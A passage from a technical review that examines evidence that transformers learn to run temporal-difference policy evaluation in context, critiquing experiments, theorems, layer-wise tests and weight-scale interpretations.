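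A plausible reason is that fixed features or fixed dynamics allow a specialised shortcut to compete with a general method. If the features never change, a given feature vector always belongs to the same state, and the weights can store facts about that state. If the dynamics never change, the weights can store regularities in the state transitions. A network trained in a single environment may therefore predict values well without implementing TD, so results from randomised chains shouldn't be assumed to apply to it.

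The group also used multi-task TD to train a recurrent network with three layers of four tanh units each. Its value error fell over the first 1,000 tasks and then stayed low. But when they tested the trained network on 500 tasks from each of two families, its error rose as the context got longer. More experience made its estimates worse, so it had not learned a useful policy evaluation algorithm.

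This result is a good warning against relying on the training curve, which looked like successful learning. It is less convincing as a comparison between architectures. With four features, a batch TD step depends on the averages $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ (the average of reward times features), which together contain 20 numbers, but the recurrent network's hidden state has only 12. The network also had to compress the context before it received the query. A larger recurrent network might do better.

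### The softmax experiment of 2026

*Beyond Linear Attention* compares the weights of softmax networks with a proven construction. The researchers trained a three-layer network, whose layers share their weights, on 3,000 tasks from Boyan's chain and repeated this with five seeds.

In the hand-written version, the value matrix $V$ combines the reward, the discounted next value and the current value with coefficients 1, 1 and −1, which gives the TD error. The score matrix $A$ (unrelated to the $A$ in TD's fixed-point equation) is the identity on the features. The group defined an emergence score between 0 and 1 for each matrix:

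- The $V$ score is zero unless the three coefficients have the signs +, +, −. If they do, it measures how similar they are in size. Coefficients of 1, 0.5 and −0.3, for example, score 0.56.
- The $A$ score multiplies two quantities, namely how much of the feature block's weight lies on its diagonal and how equal the diagonal entries are.

Both scores are incomplete. The $V$ score leaves out the four entries that would mix the state's features into the update. A diagonal of equal negative entries would get a perfect $A$ score, as the paper partly acknowledges, even though such a network would attend least to the most similar states. Still, the published matrices show the right signs in $V$ and a sharply diagonal feature block in $A$.

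During training, the share of attention that the context columns placed on themselves also grew. The $A$ score was high across a wide range of these shares, but the $V$ score began to rise only once the share reached an intermediate level. The group concludes that the TD error's coefficients can be learned only when attention is concentrated enough. The order fits this conclusion, but the evidence is a correlation across training runs, and the share and the $V$ score could both simply rise with more training.

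A state's attention to itself does little to help estimate the query state's value. The query column can't attend to itself, and because the chain moves forward through 64 states, the query state has rarely occurred earlier in a context of 10 transitions. The estimate has to come almost entirely from other states with similar features.

Fixed masks supplied part of the solution before training. Only 30 of the 98 entries in $V$ and $A$ could change, and seven of those had no effect because the built-in shift overwrites the row they update. Of the remaining 23, seven are nonzero in the hand-written version. The masks prevented the network from altering features or rewards, and restricted the attention scores to comparisons between features. The architecture also supplied the shift between columns and the discount factor. Training still had to find the three coefficients and the diagonal, but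 the masks had already set most of the zeros in the published matrices.

The choice of checkpoint also favours the hypothesis. For each seed, the group selected the training step at which the lower of the two emergence scores was highest, and cut off the training curves there. The results therefore show that training passes close to the TD weights, but without the final weights they can't show that it stays there.

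In an additional experiment with 10 seeds, the group loosened the mask on $A$ so that rewards and stored values could also influence the attention scores, and the pattern still appeared. But to save time, they also forced every context column to put 68 percent of its attention on itself at the start, rising to 80 percent. This was a strong new constraint, and the mask on $V$ stayed the same. The softmax result is encouraging but considerably weaker than the linear one, where every entry was free.

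### Why symmetry keeps training on TD-like weights

Two kinds of theorem address why value training should lead to TD weights. One is Wang and colleagues' original result about an invariant set, the family of one-layer weights that the average training update never leaves. It consists of all weights of the form

$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \eta \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{bmatrix} cI & 0 & 0 \\ c'I & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix},$$

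where $\eta$ now stands for the corner entry of $P$, and $\eta$, $c$ and $c'$ can be any numbers.

The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that the features are independent of the dynamics and rewards, and that flipping the sign of a feature or swapping two features leaves their distribution unchanged. Suppose the weights are in the set, and consider the average update to the off-diagonal entry in the upper-left block that links feature 1 to feature 2. Flipping the sign of feature 1 reverses this update. But the flipped tasks are just as likely as the original ones, so the average must also stay the same, which means it is zero. Swapping features shows in the same way that all diagonal entries receive equal updates. Random features between −1 and 1 satisfy these assumptions, which may partly explain why the learned matrices look so clean.

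In the theorem's set, only weights with $c' = 0$ give the one-layer TD step. With any other $c'$, the network also credits each reward to the state that follows it. The set includes weights that produce steps in the wrong direction and weights that are all zero. There is no proof that training enters the set. The one-layer case cannot explain bootstrapping, which starts only at the second layer.

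The negative results show that this argument can't be the whole explanation. The symmetry assumptions still hold when the dynamics are fixed, so the invariant set exists there too, but Wang and colleagues did not observe in-context TD in that case. Something about varied dynamics, other than symmetry between features, must lead training towards TD.

### What it means for TD weights to be a global minimiser

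*Towards Provable Emergence* takes the other route and covers many layers. It measures the size of the average training update,

$$J(\theta) = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\delta\,\nabla_\theta \text{TF}(Z;\theta)\right] \right\|_1,$$

where $\delta$ is the TD error of the network's own predictions for the query. This quantity can't be negative. Wang and colleagues proved that for the hand-written TD weights it goes to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity, which makes these weights a global minimiser in that limit. The theorem requires shared weights, prompts with the exact transition probabilities and matrices in which many entries are fixed at zero.

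In the proof, the expected TD error with $L$ layers is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest reward, while the gradient grows no faster than about $L^2$. The resulting bound eventually shrinks as layers are added, but for $\gamma = 0.9$ its leading term grows until about 19 layers, and at the experiment's 30 layers it is still several times larger than at three. The theorem is therefore little guide to networks of the sizes that anyone has trained.

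Multi-task TD is a semi-gradient method and does not descend $J$. Because $J$ is zero at the predicted weights, the average update there is zero, so training that starts exactly there has no average tendency to leave. This doesn't guarantee that training moves towards them from elsewhere, or returns to them after a small disturbance. Without the restrictions on the matrices, a network with all weights at zero also has $J = 0$. It outputs 0 for every query, and its gradient vanishes because every layer multiplies $P$ by $Q$. The theorem excludes this case by fixing the corner entry of $P$ at 1.

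Even within the restrictions, other weights should also be global minimisers. With the theorem's prompts, TD with any step size between 0 and 1 reaches the true values in the limit of infinitely many layers, and so does residual gradient with a small enough step. In both cases the expected TD error shrinks to zero geometrically, and the same argument about the two rates should apply. Global optimality therefore can't explain why training produced TD rather than residual gradient. A better explanation would probably compare how much each update reduces the value error over a small, fixed number of layers. The Monte Carlo version of the theorem, which the paper also proves, has the same limitations.

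Xie and colleagues proved a similar result for chain-of-thought, in the limit of many generated columns. They replaced the exact probabilities with sampled trajectories, all from a single task, so the theorem can't explain why varied tasks matter. They describe their weights as one global minimiser and note that others may produce the same update.

The version for softmax attention needs the context to grow first and the number of layers afterwards. Its bound contains the term

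$$\frac{L\,(2+\gamma)^{2L}}{n},$$

multiplied by a constant. With 10 layers and $\gamma = 0.9$, the context would need about 18 billion transitions to bring this fraction down to 1. With the three layers and 10 transitions of the experiment, it is about 180. The theorem also assumes the strong self-attention that the paper's convergence result needs.

For networks that learn from a teacher, *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* proves that gradient descent converges at an exponential rate to a set of equivalent Q-learning weights. Many weights are equivalent because the two layers can encode the same quantities in different ways, provided that the second layer decodes what the first has encoded. Halving the softmax temperature, which makes action choices sharper, multiplies the worst-case number of training steps by about 32.

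However, as with the SARSA network in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, the training target is the update itself, and the proof covers only starting points close to the solution. For networks that learn only from value estimates, the evidence that training reaches TD is still experimental.

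## Layer-wise outputs: do value estimates converge through the network?

Researchers can identify a network's algorithm from its matrices only if the matrices resemble a known construction. Otherwise, they can look for evidence in the layers' outputs. If every layer performs one TD step, an unfinished value estimate should already exist halfway through the network, and each later layer should change it by an amount that researchers can calculate in advance.

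### Taking an estimate from every layer

Wang and colleagues define the output of their linear network as the bottom entry of the query column after the last layer, with the sign flipped. The layer-wise method applies this rule to every layer:

1. Freeze the trained weights, and draw new tasks with a context for each.
2. Run the network on each context and save the full matrix $Z_l$ after every layer.
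3. Read the estimate from each $Z_l$ by the last layer's rule, without fitting or rescaling anything.
4. Repeat this with every other state as the query. The mask keeps the query from affecting the context columns, so these runs together give the whole value function at every layer.
5. Read the TD errors from the bottom row of the context columns, or compute them from the estimates if the network doesn't store them.
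6. Plot the errors against the number of layers on a logarithmic scale, for single contexts as well as for the average.

The softmax network in *Beyond Linear Attention* needs a different fourth step because its query is also the last next state in the data. The network's estimates for the other states come from the value entries of the context columns.

Averaging over tasks can hide the pattern the method is meant to detect. Suppose each layer halves the error on half of the contexts and reduces it by only 10 percent on the rest. On a logarithmic scale, the error for each context then falls in a straight line, but the average error follows a curve that flattens out, falling to 0.70 of its original value after one layer, 0.31 after five and 0.17 after ten. At later layers the slow contexts account for almost all of the average, and a single context on which the estimates diverge can dominate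 it.

The choice of error matters even more. Take the two-state example again, in which A leads to B with a reward of 1 and B leads back to A with no reward, but with a discount factor of 0.9. The true values are 5.26 and 4.74. With a step size of 1, TD gives:

| Layers completed | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Mean squared TD error | Average error of the values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 5.00 |
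| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.226 | 4.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.204 | 4.51 |
| 10 | 2.27 | 1.74 | 0.090 | 2.99 |
| 30 | 4.19 | 3.66 | 0.012 | 1.07 |

The first layer removes more than half of the squared TD error but only 5 percent of the value error. After 30 layers, the squared TD error is down by 98 percent, but the estimates are still about a fifth too low. An error that all the estimates share appears in the TD errors at only a tenth of its size here, and squaring shrinks it further. On a plot of TD loss (the mean squared TD error) against depth, a network can therefore appear to have converged long before its values are accurate.

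Most published curves do not have depth on the horizontal axis. The curves for 15-layer networks in Wang and colleagues' work and in *Beyond Linear Attention* plot value error against context length. Any sensible estimator improves with more data, so these curves do not show whether the value estimates converge from layer to layer.

### The robot-arm experiments

He and colleagues tested their kernel construction on MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. They used five domains, where the arm has to move an object, move it past a wall, put it on a shelf, slide a plate or press a button. Each domain has 50 tasks with different goals and comes with a near-optimal policy. They added three levels of random noise to the policy's actions, which makes 150 policy evaluation tasks per domain.

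| Domain | Noise added (standard deviation) | Estimated value of the initial state | Kernel temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-Place | 0, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.52, 1.31, 0.79 | 10 |
| Pick-Place-Wall | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.91, 0.54, 0.16 | 10 |
| Shelf-Place | 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 2.06, 1.98, 1.06 | 10 |
| Plate-Slide | 0, 0.5, 0.9 | 10.33, 9.89, 9.12 | 10 |
| Button-Press | 0, 0.6, 0.9 | 3.01, 2.94, 2.87 | 2.5 |

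The network had 30 layers and a context of 1,000 transitions. Each state was described by 39 numbers, and the discount factor was 0.9. The attention weights were written by hand and kept fixed, so training adjusted only $\alpha$, the scale of the layers' corrections, to reduce the TD loss on the noisiest tasks. The group measured the TD loss at many points during training, each time on five tasks sampled from different noise levels.

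The loss fell in all five domains, including at the noise levels that training had left out. The convergence that He et al. describe is over the course of training, not through the layers. Each point on their loss curves comes from the output after all 30 layers, and only $\alpha$ changes between points. The curves show that, with a suitable step size, 30 rounds of kernel TD reduce the TD errors on realistic tasks. They don't show how the estimates change from layer to layer, and they can't test whether the network runs TD, because the hand-written weights guarantee that it does.

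The curves also track TD loss, not error against true values. The group had estimates of the initial states' values, shown in the table, but used them for a different comparison. They point out that the curves for the three noise levels lie close together in Button-Press, where the initial values are similar. One would expect similar values to go with similar losses even if the tasks differed only in reward scale. In the construction, the attention scores depend only on the states, so multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies every estimate and every TD error by ten, and the loss by a hundred. A lower curve may therefore reflect only smaller rewards. A fairer comparison would divide each loss by the mean squared reward, which is the TD loss of a network that always outputs 0.

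For comparison, the group ran the linear transformer of Wang and colleagues on the same tasks, and its TD loss failed to converge. They attribute this to the restriction to linear value functions, which would explain a loss that levels off too high and may well be the main reason. However, the linear network was trained with a learning rate of 0.001, while the kernel network used 0.01 in four domains and 0.0001 in Button-Press. Without a search over learning rates for both networks, we can't tell whether the linear network failed because its function class is too small or because its learning rate didn't suit the tasks.

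### Transfer between domains

He and colleagues tested whether one network can serve several domains. They evaluated the networks trained on each domain on all five, without further training, and averaged the results over five random seeds. Networks trained on any of the four domains with a temperature of 10 generally reduced the TD loss on all four. Their loss diverged on Button-Press, and networks trained on Button-Press diverged on the other domains.

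Plate-Slide was the one exception among the four. Networks trained on Pick-Place at first improved on it as well, but their loss there diverged towards the end of training. The group suggests that the values in Plate-Slide have a very different range, and that adapting $\alpha$ and the temperature too much moved the kernel's function space away from what this domain needs.

The step size $\alpha$ is a more likely cause. In kernel TD, each layer multiplies the list of TD errors by a fixed matrix, which depends on the states in the context, the discount factor, the temperature and $\alpha$. The rewards affect only the initial list, so a different range of values can't make a stable computation diverge. Nor does $\alpha$ affect which functions the kernel can represent. But the largest stable step size differs between domains. If training on Pick-Place kept raising $\alpha$, the loss on Plate-Slide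 would fall until $\alpha$ passed the limit for Plate-Slide and then explode, which is what the curves look like.

The same applies to Button-Press. At a temperature of 2.5, each similarity score is the fourth power of the score at a temperature of 10, so a step size that suits one temperature can be far too large for the other. He et al. may be right that Button-Press needs a narrower kernel, but a poor kernel alone would make the loss level off too high or fall too slowly. Their matrix of transfer results probably reflects step sizes as much as shared function spaces. Anyone with the saved values of $\alpha$ and the contexts could check this by computing the step-size limit for each domain.

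### Where the values jump

All these losses come from the first steps of each episode. He and colleagues left out the later steps because the value function of the original MetaWorld tasks has large jumps, which a smooth kernel fits poorly because it gives similar states similar estimates. In their example of a fully trained network on Pick-Place, the square root of the TD loss starts near zero and grows to the order of 10 over a whole episode, while the values reach about 100.

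A TD error of 10 is compatible with value estimates that are completely wrong, though it doesn't prove that they are, so the group shouldn't judge it small by comparing it with values of 100. Where the value stays near 100 from one step to the next, a discount factor of 0.9 implies a reward of about 10 per step, since $100 - 0.9 \times 100 = 10$. A network that output 0 for every state would therefore also have a TD error of about 10 there.

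He and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards to fix this. Dividing every reward by the same number would not help this network, because its estimates and errors would shrink in proportion, leaving the jumps just as large relative to the values. Compressing large rewards nonlinearly might help, but it would also change the value function the network is supposed to estimate.

The low losses at the start of an episode also call for caution. In Pick-Place, the initial state is worth at most 1.52, which corresponds to an average reward of about 0.15 per step, with later rewards counting for less. So the TD errors of early states would be small even if the network had learned nothing.

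### The one comparison with true values

To check the values directly, He and colleagues built an artificial process whose states are points in a square. Each step moves the point halfway towards the centre and adds a little noise. The group first chose the value function, the average similarity of a state to eight points on a circle, and then worked out the rewards that make it exactly correct. The values range from 1 at the centre to about 1.57 in the corners, and the kernel can represent them exactly.

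With 30 layers, the network reproduced this function closely, apart from the constant offset. The group also varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers with 32 transitions in the context, then varied the number of transitions from 2 to 32 with 32 layers. In both series, the estimated surface looks more like the true one as the number increases. If the networks of different depths shared the same $\alpha$, the first series is equivalent to reading one 32-layer network at five depths, and it is the closest thing in the paper to a layer-wise result. However, the results are pictures of surfaces, which show that the estimates improve but give no rate to compare with theory.

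### Why improvement with depth is weak evidence

Many trained networks would give estimates that improve steadily from layer to layer, even if they do no iterative learning in their forward pass. In an image classifier, early layers respond to lines and edges, later ones to curves, and still later ones to eyes and faces. If a researcher trains a separate read-out on each layer to predict what the picture shows, the later read-outs will do better, because faces are more informative than edges. The later layers build more informative features from the earlier ones, rather than refining a rough guess that the early layers already contained.

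A more demanding test applies the same read-out to every layer. If it extracts a sensible prediction from each one, the network must keep its prediction in a consistent format and update it from layer to layer. Language models pass this test only in part. A read-out trained on one layer works somewhat worse on other layers, and tends to work less well the further away they are.

The TD constructions meet this requirement by design, since they keep the answer in one slot and every layer adds to it. A trained network could fail it, but passing wouldn't show that the network does TD learning. If a ten-layer network computed the exact answer in its first layer and then added a tenth of it to the answer slot at every layer, a fixed read-out would return 10 percent of the right value after the first layer, 20 percent after the second, and so on up to 100. The estimates would improve at every layer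 and stay in the same format, even though the network never performed a TD step.

Failure does not rule out TD either. A network with separate weights for each layer could hold its estimates in another place or on another scale and convert them only at the end. A read-out fitted at each layer may find these estimates, but the researcher then has to show that the fitting did not create the pattern. A simple precaution is to fit the read-outs on one set of tasks and apply them to tasks with very different discount factors or dynamics.

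### How convergence rates helped in regression

Researchers studying regression faced this problem earlier and partly got around it by comparing how fast the error falls. In *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked whether a trained transformer resembles gradient descent or iterative Newton's method, a faster algorithm.

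Both algorithms look for the weights $w$ that fit a set of examples, and both have to deal with the matrix $S = X^\top X$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. Gradient descent takes repeated steps downhill. Newton's method builds up an approximate inverse $M_k$ of $S$ by

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k,$$

and multiplies it by $X^\top y$ to get the weights, where $y$ lists the targets. The remaining error of the inverse is $E_k = I - M_k S$, and a line of algebra gives $E_{k+1} = E_k^2$. Newton's method squares the error at every iteration, whereas gradient descent multiplies it by a fixed factor. Starting from an error of ½, Newton's method reaches 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256 in three iterations. Gradient descent with a factor of ½ reaches 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16.

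Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer, GPT-2-style softmax transformer on regression problems with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples. They then froze it, trained a new read-out for every layer, and looked for how many steps of each algorithm best reproduced that layer's predictions. They measured the match by the cosine similarity between the prediction errors and, in a second version, between the weights implied by the predictions.

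From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer corresponded to about three further Newton iterations. Matching the same layers with gradient descent took exponentially more steps, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient descent steps. The group then made the problems harder by stretching half of the input directions, so that the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance was 100 times the smallest. This slows gradient descent greatly but hardly affects Newton's method. The transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, as it had on the easier problems, while gradient descent needed 2,000 steps.

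These results rule out one step of plain gradient descent per layer for this network, but they identify the actual algorithm much less precisely. BFGS, another fast method that uses curvature, showed the same steady correspondence with the layers, and Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates "some second-order method". They also mention later work in which a variant of gradient descent imitates Newton's method. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method needs $k+8$ layers for $k$ iterations, or 29 layers for 21 iterations. The trained network had only 12 layers, so it must have used a different procedure, even if its outputs looked similar.

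The group's result only partly answers the objection about depth. They retrained the read-out at every layer, so it doesn't meet the demand for a single read-out. But they also trained an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) in the same way, and its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, so improvement with depth, though common, is not automatic.

### The same comparison for TD

In policy evaluation, the counterpart of Newton's method is a fast way of computing least-squares TD. Least-squares TD collects the averages $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ from the context and solves $\hat A w = \hat b$ directly, so it reaches the same $\hat w$ as batch TD. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (Giannou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with only linear attention can perform one Newton step of matrix inversion in two layers. This makes least-squares TD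 a serious rival to batch TD in deep networks, including those without a softmax.

Residual gradient is the other obvious rival. Wang and colleagues stress that their network could have learned it and settled on TD instead, but the evidence for this comes from the learned matrices. For a network with unfamiliar matrices, the speed of convergence can help. In the two-state example, a tenfold reduction of the error takes:

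| Discount factor | TD steps | Residual gradient steps | Newton iterations for least-squares TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 3 | about 10 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 22 | about 416 | 5 |
| 0.99 | about 229 | about 45,600 | 8 |

TD and residual gradient each use their best step size here, and Newton's method starts from the result of one TD step. Raising the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 19 layers for TD, about 400 for residual gradient, and only three iterations for Newton's method, or six layers if each iteration takes two. Since the linear prompt supplies the discount factor, this comparison would take little compute.

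However, a network running Newton's method can look as if it is running TD. If Newton's method starts from one TD step, its error after $k$ iterations is $(I - \alpha\hat A)^{2^k}$ times the initial error, which is exactly the error of TD after $2^k$ steps. Its successive estimates are therefore TD's estimates after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. A researcher who looks for the best-matching number of TD steps at each layer, as Fu and colleagues did with their algorithms, would find a perfect match every time. The researcher could tell the two methods apart only by how that number grows, since it doubles with each Newton iteration but rises by one with each TD step.

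### Tests that would separate TD from its rivals

A researcher can test the TD hypothesis by predicting the value estimates for each context separately. For a network with shared weights, the hypothesis leaves only the step size unknown, or a few more numbers if the layers use a preconditioner. The researcher can fit these on some contexts, then calculate the entire sequence of estimates for others without further fitting. The most useful contexts are those where the candidate algorithms' estimates differ most, and the researcher can find them by running the algorithms before running the network. The researcher can then compare the gap between the network and TD with the gap between TD and its nearest rival.

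The 30-layer networks that Wang and colleagues trained for *Towards Provable Emergence* are good candidates for this test because they repeat one layer and are deep enough to produce a useful curve of value estimates across layers. A three-layer network yields only three estimates per query, which many algorithms could match approximately.

One test is to run extra layers. A network with shared weights can apply its layer 60 times even if training used 30. If the layer performs a TD step, the estimates should keep approaching $\hat w$ at the same rate and then stay there. The imaginary network that adds a tenth of the answer at each layer would reach twice the right value after 20 layers. TD with too large a step size would also get worse, but at a rate we can compute from the context.

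Extra layers also distinguish residual gradient from TD if the same state leads to different next states. When the context includes both outcomes of the coin-toss game, TD converges to values of 1 for B and 0 for C, while residual gradient converges to ¾ and ¼. No step size makes the two methods converge to the same values.

In regression, von Oswald and colleagues applied a trained single layer repeatedly and obtained the loss curve of repeated gradient descent. Their experiment doesn't carry over directly to policy evaluation, because a one-layer network trained on that task learns the simpler weights, and applying that layer repeatedly leads to the immediate rewards. The test needs a layer that was applied at least twice in a row during training.

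The comparisons so far only observe the network. A stronger test is to change a TD error stored in it. In the two-state example with discount factor 0.5 and step size 1, the bottom row after the first layer is (0.5, 0.25, −0.5), and the second layer raises the estimate for A from 0.5 to 0.75. The first entry is the TD error on leaving A. If the researcher adds 0.2 to it before the second layer runs, a TD update would give an estimate of 0.85 instead of 0.75.

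From this point on, the network should also behave as if the reward had been 1.2, because the stored error contains the reward and no later layer reads the reward again. The estimates should converge to 1.6 for A and 0.8 for B instead of 1.33 and 0.67. A layer that only fitted immediate rewards would end at 1.2 for A and leave B at zero. With B as the query, residual gradient would lower B's estimate by 0.05 at the next layer in response to the change, where TD predicts no effect. A network that had solved the equations elsewhere and only copied the answer into the slot might not respond at all.

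Networks that store values and recompute the TD errors inside each layer, such as the one in *Beyond Linear Attention*, need a different intervention. The researcher would have to change a stored value and work out the consequences from the network's update rule.

**Contexts on which TD fails make a better test.** Accurate answers are poor evidence for any particular algorithm, since all good algorithms give them. Errors characteristic of one algorithm are much more informative. TD can diverge at every step size if how often states occur in the context doesn't match how often the policy would visit them. Suppose the only feature is 0.5 for state X and 1 for state Y, and the context contains only transitions from X to Y with a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, any increase in $w$ raises the target for X by more than it raises the estimate for X, so the gap between them grows as TD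 updates $w$.

| Layers completed | Estimate for X, TD | Estimate for X, residual gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0.91 | −0.51 |
| 10 | 6.5 | −1.03 |
| Limit | grows without bound | −1.25 |

Solving the least-squares TD equations exactly gives −1.25 directly. Newton's method reaches that value only from a suitable starting point; if it starts from a TD step, it diverges even faster than TD. None of these numbers is a sensible value for X, because the context holds no information about what follows Y. The test is useful because a network that runs TD must reproduce TD's particular wrong estimates, whereas there is no reason to expect them from a shortcut learned by training for accurate values. The features stay within the training tasks' range of −1 to 1, so an unusual input scale would not explain growing estimates. The growth must still match TD's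 rate, since a linear attention network's outputs can blow up for other reasons.

A simple check can detect some learned shortcuts, even though they may be hard to specify in advance. When the transitions are fixed, the estimates from TD, residual gradient and least-squares TD are all linear in the rewards. If the network uses one of these methods, doubling the rewards must double the estimates at every layer, and the estimates for the sum of two reward lists must equal the sum of the estimates for each list. A network that recognises familiar types of task from their rewards would generally fail this check.

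Researchers have run few of these tests, and mostly on networks whose weights they wrote themselves:

| Test | Hand-written weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every layer's estimate with TD's | Exact up to rounding, for up to 40 layers with linear attention (Wang and colleagues) and 10 layers with softmax (*Beyond Linear Attention*) | Final outputs only, for networks of one to four layers (Wang and colleagues) |
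| Predict the rate for each context | Follows from the exact match | No published result |
| Run extra layers | Depths from 2 to 32 on one artificial process (He and colleagues) | No published result for TD; done in regression |
| Change a stored TD error | The proofs determine the outcome | No published result |
| Use contexts on which TD diverges | Divergence in the MetaWorld transfer runs, not planned as a test (He and colleagues) | No published result |

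The trained networks are tiny, so the tests missing from the right-hand column would take little compute. For the linear networks, the matrices already provide strong evidence, which may be why nobody has run these tests. They matter most for trained softmax networks.

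## Weight scales: can they be read as learning rates?

A layer that performs a TD step must have a step size somewhere in its weights. A researcher could therefore look for learning rates in the trained matrices without running the network, and compare them across layers. This is easy in the hand-written networks, but in trained networks the optimiser, the features and the prompt layout also affect the size of the weights, and most published plots leave out the overall scale.

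### Where the step size is

Suppose training a linear network has produced the TD pattern, with an entry $p$ in the bottom-right corner of $P$, a block $-aI$ in the upper left of $Q$ and a block $bI$ to its right. Multiplying out one layer shows that it changes the answer slot by

$$-\frac{pa}{n}\sum_{j} y_j\,\phi_j^\top \phi_q,$$

where $y_j$ is the bottom entry of context column $j$. If these entries are TD errors, the layer performs a batch TD step with learning rate $\alpha = pa$. This product is the layer's implicit learning rate.

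The block $bI$ affects only the context columns. In a network with shared weights, its size relative to $a$ sets the effective discount factor, $\gamma b/a$.

In the exponential-attention network of He and colleagues, the learning rate is in the two heads' value matrices. Multiplying the product of the query and key matrices by a number has the same effect as dividing the temperature by that number, so the product's scale and the temperature are one quantity. In *Beyond Linear Attention*, the value matrix also sets the step size. Its construction uses a step size of 1, and any other value $\alpha_l$ multiplies the whole matrix.

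The two scales therefore have different effects in the three kinds of attention:

| Attention | Doubling the value matrix | Doubling the query-key matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Doubles the step | Doubles the step |
| Exponential | Doubles the step | Squares every similarity score, which changes both the sharpness and the step |
| Softmax | Doubles the step | Sharpens attention, while the weights still add up to 1 |

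In the two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5 and softmax attention, doubling the query-key matrix raises each state's attention to itself from 73 to 88 percent. Each layer still halves the average error, but the factor by which it multiplies each state's deviation from that average changes from 0.31 to −0.14. Doubling the value matrix instead changes both factors, to 0 for the average and −0.39 for the deviation. The query-key scale therefore acts as a second learning rate that applies only to differences between the states' errors.

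A step size of 1 gives factors of 0.07 and −0.29 with exponential attention, a temperature of 1 and corrections averaged over the two transitions. Doubling the query-key matrix changes these factors to −1.10 and −3.79, so the estimates diverge even though the value matrix is unchanged.

Ratios within a matrix are easier to interpret than its overall size. In the softmax network, the value matrix combines the reward, the discounted next value and the current value with coefficients $u_1$, $u_2$ and $-u_3$. The step size is $u_3$, and the effective discount factor is $\gamma u_2/u_3$. Unequal coefficients therefore change where the estimates end up, as well as how fast they get there. For example, coefficients of 1, 0.5 and −0.3 give an effective discount factor of 1.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. A deep network with these weights would diverge, even though they score 0.56 out of 1 on the emergence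 measure for this matrix.

### What researchers have measured

He and colleagues provide the clearest case of a learned learning rate. They fixed the attention weights by hand, so the factor $\alpha$ that scales each layer's correction can only represent a learning rate, and they rightly call it the "effective learning rate" of the forward-pass computation. But they don't publish the trained values of $\alpha$ or any per-layer weight distributions.

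It is unclear whether the layers had different learning rates. He and colleagues introduce $\alpha$ as a single scalar but later refer to "scaling coefficients" between layers. A single scalar would have the same value in all 30 layers, so its distribution over layers would have no spread. They also describe the temperature inconsistently. They list it as a fixed setting and say that they trained only the scaling, but they partly blame the failed transfer to Plate-Slide on excessive adaptation of the temperature.

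For their comparison with batch TD, Wang and colleagues trained the step size $\alpha$ of the hand-written network instead of using a line search, as von Oswald and colleagues had done for regression. Wang and colleagues report that $\alpha$ "quickly converges" but do not give the value it converges to.

Features drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 have a mean square of 1/3, and different states have independent features, so the matrix $\hat A$ that governs convergence is close to $I/3$ when averaged over tasks. If every context matched this average, a step size of 3 would remove the error in one step. But the eigenvalues vary a lot between contexts, and larger eigenvalues require smaller steps. A rough estimate of the learning rate is therefore of order 1, and a value of 0.01 or 100 would be surprising.

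The obvious comparison is between this fitted $\alpha$ and the product $pa$ in the fully trained network. Wang and colleagues could have made it, but readers can't make it from the plots, because rescaling has removed the step size. Multiplying the plotted entries would give a learning rate of about 1 for every network with the TD pattern, whatever its real learning rate.

*Beyond Linear Attention* rescales its plotted matrices in the same way, and its emergence scores ignore overall size. Its closest substitute for a measured scale is the share of attention that context columns place on themselves. This share is a better measure of sharpness than the size of the query-key matrix because it includes the effects of the features and the softmax temperature, which was 1.2 in the experiments.

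Rescaling preserves ratios within a matrix, so the plots still show the effective discount factor. But in a trained version of the two-head exponential network, $-\alpha$ and $\gamma\alpha$ would be in different matrices, so rescaling each matrix separately would remove the discount factor along with the step size.

### Why a single scale means little

Only the product of $P$ and $Q$ affects a linear layer's output, so their individual sizes depend largely on the optimiser. Under plain gradient updates with small steps, the sum of squared entries grows by the same amount in $P$ as in $Q$. This also holds for the semi-gradient updates of multi-task TD.

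If both matrices start out small, the two sums therefore end up nearly equal. With four features, the TD pattern has one large entry in $P$ and eight in $Q$, which gives $p^2 = 8a^2$. For a learning rate of 1, $p$ would be about 1.68 and $a$ about 0.59. With eight features, $p$ would be 2 and $a$ would be 0.5. Both networks would run TD at the same rate, although the second would appear to learn faster in a plot of $P$ alone.

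Wang and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the size of each entry's updates separately. It tends to move all entries at similar speeds, so it would probably leave $p$ and $a$ closer together, though again the algorithm would be the same.

Summary statistics have a similar problem. If a layer lacks the block $bI$ but is otherwise unchanged, the norm of $Q$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is 29 percent smaller. A researcher who plotted this norm for each layer might conclude that the learning rate decays with depth, even though $pa$ is constant.

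Even the correct product $pa$ is meaningful only relative to the size of the features. Doubling every feature and dividing $P$ by four leaves all the value estimates unchanged. A network that computes its own features in earlier layers could make both changes during training, so its learning rate would have no fixed unit.

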